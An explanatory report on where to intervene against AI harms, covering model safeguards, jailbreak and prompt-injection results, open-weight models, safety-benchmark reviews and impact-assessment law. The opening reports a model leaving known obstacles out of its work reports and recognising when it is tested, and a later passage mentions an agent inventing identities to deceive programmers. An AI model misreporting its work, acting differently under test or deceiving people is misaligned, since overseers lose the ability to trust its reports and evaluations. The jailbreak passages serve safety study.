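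However, the gate is itself an institution with its own pressures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation, while it was raising money and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, states that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Outsiders cannot tell whether the newer model was clearly better than the cancelled one or OpenAI was applying a lower standard.

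GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when tested, the developer loses the clear view of its behaviour that was supposed to justify acting on the model itself. A deployer can hardly see more than the developer, but logs of an agent's real work at least record behaviour that mattered.

### Ways around the safeguards

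A model trained to refuse harmful requests will not always do so. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Over successive models, its testers had gone from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests. Two months later, AISI published an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

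Proponents reply that a safeguard can help without being perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, up from 96.23% before Astra. This means attacks went from succeeding about once in 27 attempts to about once in 480. Every product built on the model benefits at once, which is consistent with the leverage argument. But OpenAI ran the test with its own automated attacker, and more imaginative people may do better.

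A safety gain in one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than expected based on earlier models, and compensated by adjusting what the model would refuse. A safeguard in the model can be lost in any round of training, much as a workplace routine can be lost when staff change.

Several hours of work is enough to deter a casual user but not a determined group. The hypothetical calculation about epidemics also counts against refusals, since being inside the model does not make a safeguard any better if 1% of attackers can defeat it. Developers can respond by adding more layers of safeguards. OpenAI says the classifiers it runs alongside the model make attacks much harder, and its jailbreak tests leave them out. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as a possible risk. This partly answers the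 objection that a model lacks context, because the developer supplies some from outside the conversation.

Developers can also limit who uses a model's capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to selected users. Axios also quoted OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That claim covers filters and monitoring as well as the model, so it supports action by the developer more than it supports training alone.

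### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its extra layers of protection no longer apply. Users can run the model on their own machines, where nobody checks who they are or reviews their accounts, and they can train it further. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

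One response is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering removed the dangerous ability and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). Anyone who has the missing data and the skill to use it may therefore be able to undo even a change made this early.

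Critics of strict controls ask how much an open model adds to what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and reviews the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier studies of misuse and found that, for most threats, the research was not enough to establish the size of the marginal risk.

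Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one release, but it can mislead over a series. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, and regulators consider 10% too small an increase to act on. After ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, although nobody approved an increase that large. Comparing each release with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2023, would avoid this, but it would blame the latest developer for what others had already made possible.

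Marginal risk also changes over time. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its previous flagship could not solve the Zero Energy network at all, so the marginal risk was probably considerable. Once several freely available models can solve a similar network, restricting one more will do little. Anyone arguing for acting on the model therefore has to state how long the action will be useful.

### What to do with the delay

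Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly that governments cannot keep the capability from spreading for long without intrusive control over computing. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She proposes that governments and companies use that time to prepare for a world in which anyone may have the capability.

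Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had described such preparations in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. An organisation facing cyberattacks, for instance, might take a vulnerable system offline, install better detection or keep backups. Anderljung co-wrote the paper, so some advocates of frontier regulation seem to regard the two approaches as complementary.

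GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If AISI's estimate of the gap holds, an open-weight model with the same cybersecurity skills should appear between January and April 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has responded in the way Toner recommends. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the centre advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security, but added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

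A few months may not be enough. A hospital group that needs nine months to replace its weakest systems but has a buffer of only five would be exposed for four months. If developers gave defenders access two months before everyone else, and this did not help other companies catch up sooner, the exposure would fall to two months. Controls on a model can therefore be worth having even if they are certain to fail eventually, but if the hospital does not use the extra time to make changes, they only postpone the harm.

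### When each point of intervention is better

Acting on the model is the better choice when an output or action is dangerous almost wherever it occurs and few people have a legitimate use for it. Detailed instructions for growing a lethal virus meet both conditions, as does an agent inventing identities to deceive programmers. The case is also strong when the same fault appears in many deployments, or when the first accident would be too large for developers to wait and learn from it. In every case the change to the model has to last, which is easier to ensure when the model runs only on its developer's servers.

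A deployer or regulator can do more when accurate output causes the harm, as the face recognition calculation showed. The same is true when most of the harm occurs in a few places whose staff could catch the errors, or when telling good use from bad depends on facts the model never receives. Once capable open models are in circulation, only defences around potential victims still work against every attacker.

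Some harm is easiest to stop in the developer's service. The developer can review accounts for suspicious patterns, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, and can refuse its strongest tools to customers who will not identify themselves. These measures work best against misuse that takes many attempts, and only while the offender cannot download an equally good model.

The conditions conflict when agents take harmful actions nobody asked for. Such behaviour is wrong in nearly every setting, so developers have good reason to train against it. But a company that gives GPT-6 Astra access to its systems cannot tell from the published tests whether its work is more like OpenAI's coding tasks or AISI's simulations. Until it can tell, it needs a barrier that would stop harmful actions even if the training failed.

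## Reviews of safety tests and proposals for layered evaluation

A company choosing a model relies mostly on tests that other people designed, ran and published. Since 2023 several research teams have reviewed what those tests measure, and one has worked backwards from public reports of harm.

### What the published tests measure

In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of. They included a test only if someone had run it on a generative system and published the results. They sorted the tests by type of harm, by type of output, and by whether each test examined the system alone, people using it, or its effects on society.

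A survey of safety tests found three gaps. Tests were scarce for whole categories of harm, such as privacy leaks, manipulation of users, and damage to jobs and the environment. Few tests studied users or society. Three quarters of all tests covered text, while only four covered audio and none covered video. Coverage was narrow even where tests were plentiful. Of 83 tests of how systems represent groups of people, one in six examined whether a system associates certain jobs with men or women. The survey relied on its compilers' knowledge of existing tests, and they did not claim it was complete.

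*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, and classifies each one by hand. Of these, 170 (81%) test for risks their designers already understood, using triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, for instance by generating variations on a harmful prompt. Five test for problems known from other research, such as the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

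About two thirds of the benchmarks (143) tested single exchanges, not conversations, and 166 relied mainly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave reasons for the distinction. Under a pass-or-fail rate, a rude reply and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their counts as rough trends because the counts come from manual coding.

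The counts also miss most studies of hospitals and courts, since researchers rarely present such studies as benchmarks. They give an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every large developer runs. Neither review compared test scores with later harm, so the reviews show what testers leave unmeasured but not how badly existing scores predict harm.

### The same instruction given to three models

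Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examined a smaller set in more detail. They picked ten influential alignment benchmarks and, as a control, one that tests AI judges. They later added five more. Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of how a system works with its user. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (the measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement).

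None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a system helps users check its answers, and only one gave partial credit for letting users steer how the system reaches a result. WildBench was built from more than a million real conversations, but it grades one response at a time. Realistic data therefore does not make a test realistic if the scoring leaves out the rest of the conversation.

Vishwarupe and colleagues support the conceptual claim with two hypothetical medical products that use the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two products, although one may be much safer.

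They then tested the idea on real models with 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, 12 of which left out information the model needed. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered all 15 under four sets of background instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table gives the average score, on a scale of 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer to the 12 incomplete questions.

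| Background instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask clarifying questions first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and get agreement | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user verify the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help with verification raised Claude's score to the maximum and made no difference to GPT-4o's. Llama did better with no special instruction. Each figure is based on only 12 transcripts. No users took part, so the test does not show whether anyone would have checked an answer.

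Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the gap cannot be closed at the model level. However, their experiment, which used fixed prompts, also found that two deployers who wrote identical instructions would get different behaviour if they chose different models. This is a good argument for testing models together with the instructions they will run under, which a deployer can do offline.

### 1,331 reports of harm to children

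*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from harm instead of tests, using 1,331 public reports in which AI played a material part and at least one person under 18 was harmed or plausibly could have been. Most reports came from the OECD's incident monitor, and the rest from two other public databases. Two researchers classified each report by the type of harm and the failure most directly involved, and settled disagreements by discussion.

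The most common harms were to children's dignity or identity (475 reports), mostly through sexualised images, and to their mental health (409 reports). Model faults accounted for about one in seven of the main failures.

| Main failure | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, governed or deployed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

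Before the discussions, the two researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify failures. Their agreement scored 0.67, on a scale where statisticians usually want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The researchers disagreed most about neighbouring categories, such as whether a company had broken a rule or merely a social expectation. Both of those categories belong to the first row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the finer counts.

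A harder problem is that Jiao and colleagues assign each report only one main failure. When Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They classified this as a deployment failure, but a tester using such an account could have found the problem in an afternoon. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues classified this as a model failure, although they attribute its severity to the lack of a human check before the police response.

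Knowing the type of failure also does not settle where to prevent it. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils used an image app to make fake nude pictures of classmates, which Jiao and colleagues count as misuse. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so age checks or warnings for its users would not have protected them. Jiao and colleagues recommend consent checks and limits on what the software will generate, which are largely the developer's job.

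Public reports also favour sudden, shocking events over slow ones, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. The paper's title suggests that the systems had passed safety tests, but the researchers did not record test scores, so their study is better evidence about where harm occurs than about the predictive claim. One of their examples does explain why tests of single exchanges could miss harm, since a companion chatbot might never send an unacceptable message and still make a teenager dependent on it over several weeks.

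### Misinformation at three layers

Weidinger and colleagues proposed testing at three layers to fill the gaps they had found. The first is capability evaluation, which here includes checks on training data. The second is human interaction evaluation, and the third is systemic impact evaluation, which covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. At each layer, evaluators choose something observable that indicates the harm, measure it, and judge the result against a standard. They can work on all three layers at once. Before a system is released, for example, an economist can study how a similar technology affected jobs.

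Weidinger and colleagues' main example is misinformation. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The harm depended on a system that could make the picture, people who believed it and newsrooms that did not check it. The table shows how evaluators could study such a case. The last column is illustrative, because Weidinger and colleagues set no threshold for stopping a release.

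| Layer | What to measure | Method | Who is best placed | Result that could change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether output is false, looks real and concerns sensitive subjects such as elections | Comparison with reference sources, human ratings, deliberate attempts to produce false stories | The model's developer, with outside auditors | The system readily produces convincing pictures of invented attacks, so the developer adds restrictions |
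| Human interaction | Whether people believe the output and change their views | Experiments and user studies | The company that builds the product | Readers believe false stories despite warning labels, so the company leaves the feature out of its news app |
| Systemic impact | Trust in the media and how much false synthetic material circulates | Repeated surveys, samples of what the public sees, comparisons of places with and without access | Governments and independent researchers | False pictures from a limited release keep reaching news outlets, so the developer delays the full release |

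A capability evaluation of factual accuracy is a weak guide to misinformation. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to deceive anyone, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if its caption is wrong. Automatic realism scores also help little, since critics have found that some of them match human judgement poorly.

Tests with people can also uncover a safeguard's side effects. For example, labelling some content as fake can make readers trust unlabelled content more, even when it is false. A developer who checked only whether the labels appeared correctly would conclude that the safeguard worked. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also belong to this layer.

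Weidinger and colleagues say acceptable results should vary by use, with a stricter standard for false statements in a news app than in a tool for writing fiction. They want expert groups or democratic institutions, not just developers, to set these standards. They also want teams separate from the developers to run the tests early enough to affect decisions, and they want organisations to have the power to delay a release or suspend a product. Their framework can reveal disagreements between layers, such as when a new model produces fewer made-up facts but changes people's minds more easily. They don't explain how to decide in these cases.

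### Few evaluations of institutions or society

Weidinger and colleagues found little work at the third layer in 2023. One of the clearest examples was a study comparing activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, in places with different levels of access to ChatGPT. Such a study can show whether a chatbot is drawing people away from a public source of knowledge. Several companies had also run experiments to measure how AI assistance affects productivity. Many of the other examples concerned older technologies, including research that linked digital media use to lower political trust.

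The count of incidents involving children is also a kind of third-layer evaluation, since Weidinger and colleagues list pooling reported harms among its methods. Like METR's count of misbehaving agents, it has no total to compare with, so it cannot give a rate. The Kentucky studies of judges and risk scores come closer to what the framework requires, because they measured what a whole court system did before and after a change. However, they studied a simple scoring tool that the law required from a known date. Most workplaces have no such starting date for a general-purpose chatbot, which makes a before-and-after comparison much harder.

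### From a test score to an estimate of harm

Yu and colleagues propose that safety testing follow the rules of measurement science, rather than adding layers to it. A thermometer reading means the same thing everywhere because its scale is fixed to physical events such as the freezing of water. A toxicity score has no such anchor, so halving it may not halve the abuse that users see. Some benchmarks also do not measure what their names suggest. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test of harmful stereotypes that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

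One remedy is to combine test results with estimates of how often a situation arises. For each type of request, Yu and colleagues multiply the share that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such a request. In a benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of a large collection of real chats, and hateful requests about 0.14%. The estimated rate of unsafe answers is about 1 in 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a much larger relative difference than the one between the refusal rates. The calculation assumes that people phrase their requests much as the testers did, and that every answer the model does not refuse is harmful.

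Yu and colleagues extended this to teenagers in the United States who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave a less than good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers estimated its platform's share of users at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude. The same improvement to both models would help many more teenagers on the more popular platform.

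Yu and colleagues stress that the burden is an estimate of exposure, not a count of injured teenagers. They had to assume how often teenagers ask for such advice, and they used a model to grade the answers. Its grades matched a human expert's exactly on 77% of the 30 answers they checked. Multiplying test results by assumed usage can make a test more informative about deployment, but checking the estimate still requires observing the deployment.

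### Auditing the whole supply chain

A product's behaviour also depends on the software and companies between the model and the user. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh call the way these parts affect each other a "cascade". In their example, an employee tells his company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. The chatbot retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis. A model then writes a response that treats it as one, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress.

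Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outside service wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 ordinary complaints when a tester sends only the complaint, and that the added messages about late nights raise this to 80. Every part may still have passed its own test. An auditor who tests the finished chatbot would notice the false alarms but might not find their cause. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits to trace information from one part to the next, as well as test the model and the final product. Their paper proposes research directions and does not report such an audit.

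Access is the main obstacle. The model's developer cannot normally see a customer's database, and the customer cannot see how the developer trained the model. Neumann and Singh point out that publishing a model's weights solves only part of the problem, because the software around the model may remain secret. An audit of the whole chain would need every company in it to cooperate, and the company responsible for a fault has the least reason to do so.

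Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest an easier step that requires no new access. Anyone who claims that a model is aligned would publish a short profile stating what they tested, which instructions and software they used with the model, and which deployments the results cover. "Not measured" would be an acceptable entry. A developer could fill the profile with such entries, but a buyer would then see that the claim about safe use was based only on tests of the model itself.

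### Cost, delay and cause

The strongest practical argument for benchmarks is that they are cheap and anybody can repeat them. A developer can run one every week during training, while a study of a hospital ward may take months and apply only to that ward. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the field overvalues comparison if the numbers do not measure what people want to know. They propose testing every model with the same fixed instructions and software. This would make tests of interaction comparable but also tie them to one set-up that few real deployments share.

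Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge a timing dilemma that long predates generative AI. A technology is easier to change early in its development, when people know little about its effects, than after they know them. Forecasts and small trial releases help, but a successful trial can mislead, because an effect found in one firm may disappear when all its competitors adopt the same tool. Monitoring a gradual release helps most while the developer can still withdraw the product.

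Even with enough time, researchers may struggle to identify the cause of a change in society. A fall in public trust in the news could result from synthetic pictures, a political scandal or both. Researchers can sometimes separate the causes by using an outside event, such as a new law that affects access in only one place. Weidinger and colleagues warn that such events are limited in number and that the method needs strong assumptions. Small harms to many people are especially hard to detect, as was the case for years with the suspected link between social media and eating disorders.

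Companies already collect a great deal of data on how people use their products, but the usual measures, such as time spent or task completion, mainly show whether a product meets the company's own goals. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that these measures do not show whether users can check an answer. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. Access to more data would help outside evaluators only if they could also choose what to measure.

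### Incomplete and never neutral

Weidinger and colleagues do not claim that three layers would catch everything. Evaluators cannot test for failures nobody has imagined. Some tests would also burden the people they are meant to protect. To find out whether a system works equally well for everybody, evaluators may have to record people's ethnicity or sexual orientation. People may reasonably refuse if they expect the record to be used against them.

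Evaluators make value judgements at every stage, including which harms to test for, which errors are worse, whose judgement counts as correct and what level of failure is acceptable. The people who label examples for AI developers are often younger and better educated than the public, so they may disagree with the people who receive a reply about whether it is offensive. Weidinger and colleagues recommend publishing these choices and letting affected groups help make them. They also want outsiders to keep some tests secret, because developers may train their systems to pass published ones. This secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge whether those tests are fair.

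They also want monitoring after release and a quick way for people to report harm and obtain a remedy.

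## Impact assessments and their record

An algorithmic impact assessment is a review of whom an AI system may affect and how. Such assessments are among the few remedies that governments have written into law that do not involve changing the model itself. The organisation that wants to use the system normally carries out the assessment. Canada's federal government has required these assessments since 2020, and New York City has required a narrower audit of hiring software since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how organisations respond to these requirements.

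### From dams to software

Impact assessments come from American environmental law. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, publish the study and take comments before they go ahead. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that an agency that has done this may proceed even if its decision is unwise. Much of the Act's force comes from outsiders, who can sue an agency that left something out and sometimes stop the project until the agency has done the work. Privacy impact assessments later applied the same approach to personal data. Under the European Union's data protection law, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk to people must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

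Andrew Selbst, who later described the abstraction traps with boyd and others, proposed impact statements for predictive policing in 2017. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published a general version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. Under its proposal, a public agency would list its automated decision systems, assess how each might affect fairness and justice, and give outside researchers enough access to check its work over time. Members of the public would comment before the agency bought a system, and could challenge an inadequate assessment afterwards.

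Governments that adopted impact assessments kept the self-assessment but differed widely in the role they gave outsiders. How each scheme works depends on who fills in the assessment, who can read it, and what happens when the result is bad.

### Scoring a benefits tool in Canada

Canada's rules cover software that makes an administrative decision about somebody or helps an official make one, including software that follows fixed rules. They exclude systems in testing, and systems from before April 2020 unless a department changes them significantly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The department's own team completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the second set of results.

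Suppose a department builds a model that shows an officer a recommendation on whether to grant a disability benefit. The maximum scores below are official, but the department's scores are invented.

| Area | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including reasons for automating | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 32 |
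| Data | 55 | 27 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **94** |
| Consultations | 10 | 5 |
| Other mitigation, such as audit trails and appeals | 67 | 53 |
| **Mitigation score** | **77** | **58** |

The benefits tool's raw score of 94 is 56% of the maximum. A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% taken off its raw score, but the tool earned only 58 of 77, or 75%, so its score stays at 56%. That puts it in Level III (high impact), which covers scores from 51% to 75%. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above 75%.

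The level determines what the department has to do next. These are the main duties in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
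| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the preceding review, would have extended notice to Level I and required a senior official to approve systems at the two lower levels. The draft kept the rule that only Levels III and IV need a person to make the final decision.

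The boundary between Levels II and III therefore matters a great deal to applicants, and a department can cross it without making its model any less risky. With four more mitigation points, the team would have 62, or just over 80%, enough to reduce its raw score from 94 to 79.9, or 47%. The tool would then fall to Level II, where the software may refuse a claim with no person involved. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a team could earn four points by keeping a log of changes to the model and a record of which version made each decision, which are useful but don't replace an officer's review of the file.

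Not knowing an answer can also lower the score, because the Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, since a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it can make the score too low. If the team did not know the answers behind ten of its 94 points, it would score 84, just under 50%, and the tool would again be in Level II.

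A bad result adds duties but does not by itself stop a project. Ministers could refuse to approve a Level IV project, but enough mitigation points would reduce its score. With that reduction, a project with a raw score of 149 out of 169, or 88%, would drop to Level III and no longer need the ministers' approval under the 2023 rules.

### A published assessment from the employment insurance programme

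Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits. About 300,000 of these requests arise every year, and more than 1.7 million arose during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the programme can close the cases where the model predicts no change.

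The department gave the project 30 points and put it in Level I, so under the rules at the time it needed no outside review and no notice to claimants. An earlier version of the tool had a maximum of 126 points. If the department used that scale, the project scored 24%, and three more points would have moved it to Level II.

Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information and connects to other software. Only seven came from questions about how lasting the effects would be and what they would do to people's rights, health, income and surroundings. The department answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the effect on their economic interests would be small. It had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

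It explained the small economic effect by saying that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that need no change, which leaves unknown how many underpaid people it puts in the same group. It could also mean that nine in ten of the claims it marks as unchanged really need no change, so closing 100,000 of them would wrongly close 10,000, including some from people owed money. The department planned random manual checks and would recalculate any claim if the claimant asked, but people who do not know they were underpaid have no reason to ask.

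Parts of the form also look hurried. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six different questions, including why the effects on rights, equality and dignity would be small. It gained four risk points for saying that the system connects to other IT systems, and one mitigation point for saying that the system's information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other. One form from an old version is not enough to judge the others, but it shows that a department could publish an assessment with these faults, and that an outsider can find them because the department had to publish it.

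The number of systems that are never assessed is harder to establish. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early in the scheme that, according to the Globe and Mail, departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 automated tools in use in Canadian government, when departments had published fewer than 30 assessments. Many of these tools are probably not used to make decisions about individuals, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. During the directive's third review, stakeholders asked for open data on whether institutions comply, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had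 worked on the directive said that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one.

### Other designs: the EU, the Council of Europe and the NHS

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before certain organisations first use a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It is separate from the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models because it applies to the organisation using the system.

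The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the national regulator of the results. Public bodies generally must also enter a summary in an EU database, though police and immigration authorities use a section closed to the public. The article contains no score and no threshold above which the organisation must abandon the system. In similar cases, the organisation may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. This saves work but risks the portability trap, since the provider may have assessed the system for a different place and different people.

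The Article 27 duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed the high-risk rules in two stages, to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 27 falls in the first stage because it concerns high-risk uses such as benefits and lending, not AI built into regulated products. It therefore has no record of compliance yet.

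The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024. The method accompanies a treaty on AI but is not itself binding. Assessors first study the context and ask whether AI is suitable for the task, which is where Selbst and colleagues thought designers should begin. They then consult the people affected, estimate how severe, widespread, reversible and likely each harm would be, and plan how to prevent or remedy it. They repeat the exercise as the system or its setting changes. HUDERIA requires more judgement than Canada's questionnaire, so its results are probably harder to compare.

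The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a scheme for the National Health Service that gives the assessment more leverage. *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) describes the scheme, which applies to developers who want access to a national collection of medical images. They write a first assessment of possible harms, discuss it with a panel of patients and members of the public, and revise it. A committee then reads the revised assessment when deciding whether to grant access. Developers have a strong reason to take the process seriously because they need the images to build their products. The report describes a design for a trial, so it is not evidence that patients' comments changed a product.

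| Scheme | Who carries out the assessment | Who can read it | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now's proposal | Public agency, checked by outside researchers | Anyone | Public challenge |
| Canada | Department | Anyone | Extra duties, and approval by ministers at Level IV |
| EU, Article 27 | Organisation using the system | Regulator, with public summaries for many public bodies | Questions from the regulator |
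| Council of Europe | Left to each country | Left to each country | The organisation may change or drop the system |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Developer, with a panel of patients and the public | Anyone | Refusal of data |
| New York City | Auditor hired by the employer or the software's seller | Anyone | No required change |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires less than a full impact assessment. If an employer uses software that substantially helps to decide whom to hire or promote, an independent auditor must check it for bias every year by comparing selection rates or scores across sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The law sets no pass mark for the audit, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

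For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers with no audit report on their sites did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not help "substantially" enough to count. Employers make that decision themselves and need not publish it, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. The paper calls this "null compliance". An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups also has a reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use the figures in a discrimination case.

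The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and had access that the students lacked. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors tried to complain through the city's telephone line, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls. Even with better telephone staff, a system based on complaints could hardly have worked well, because applicants who never receive a notice do not know they have anything to complain about.

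### Who decides what counts as an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued that an "impact" is what assessors have agreed to measure in place of the harm people suffer, much as a hospital program used cost in place of illness. If the people who build or buy a system choose the measures, they can produce a careful assessment that leaves out what the people affected care about. Metcalf and colleagues still wanted assessments, but they wanted the people affected to help choose the measures and somebody with authority to be able to demand changes.

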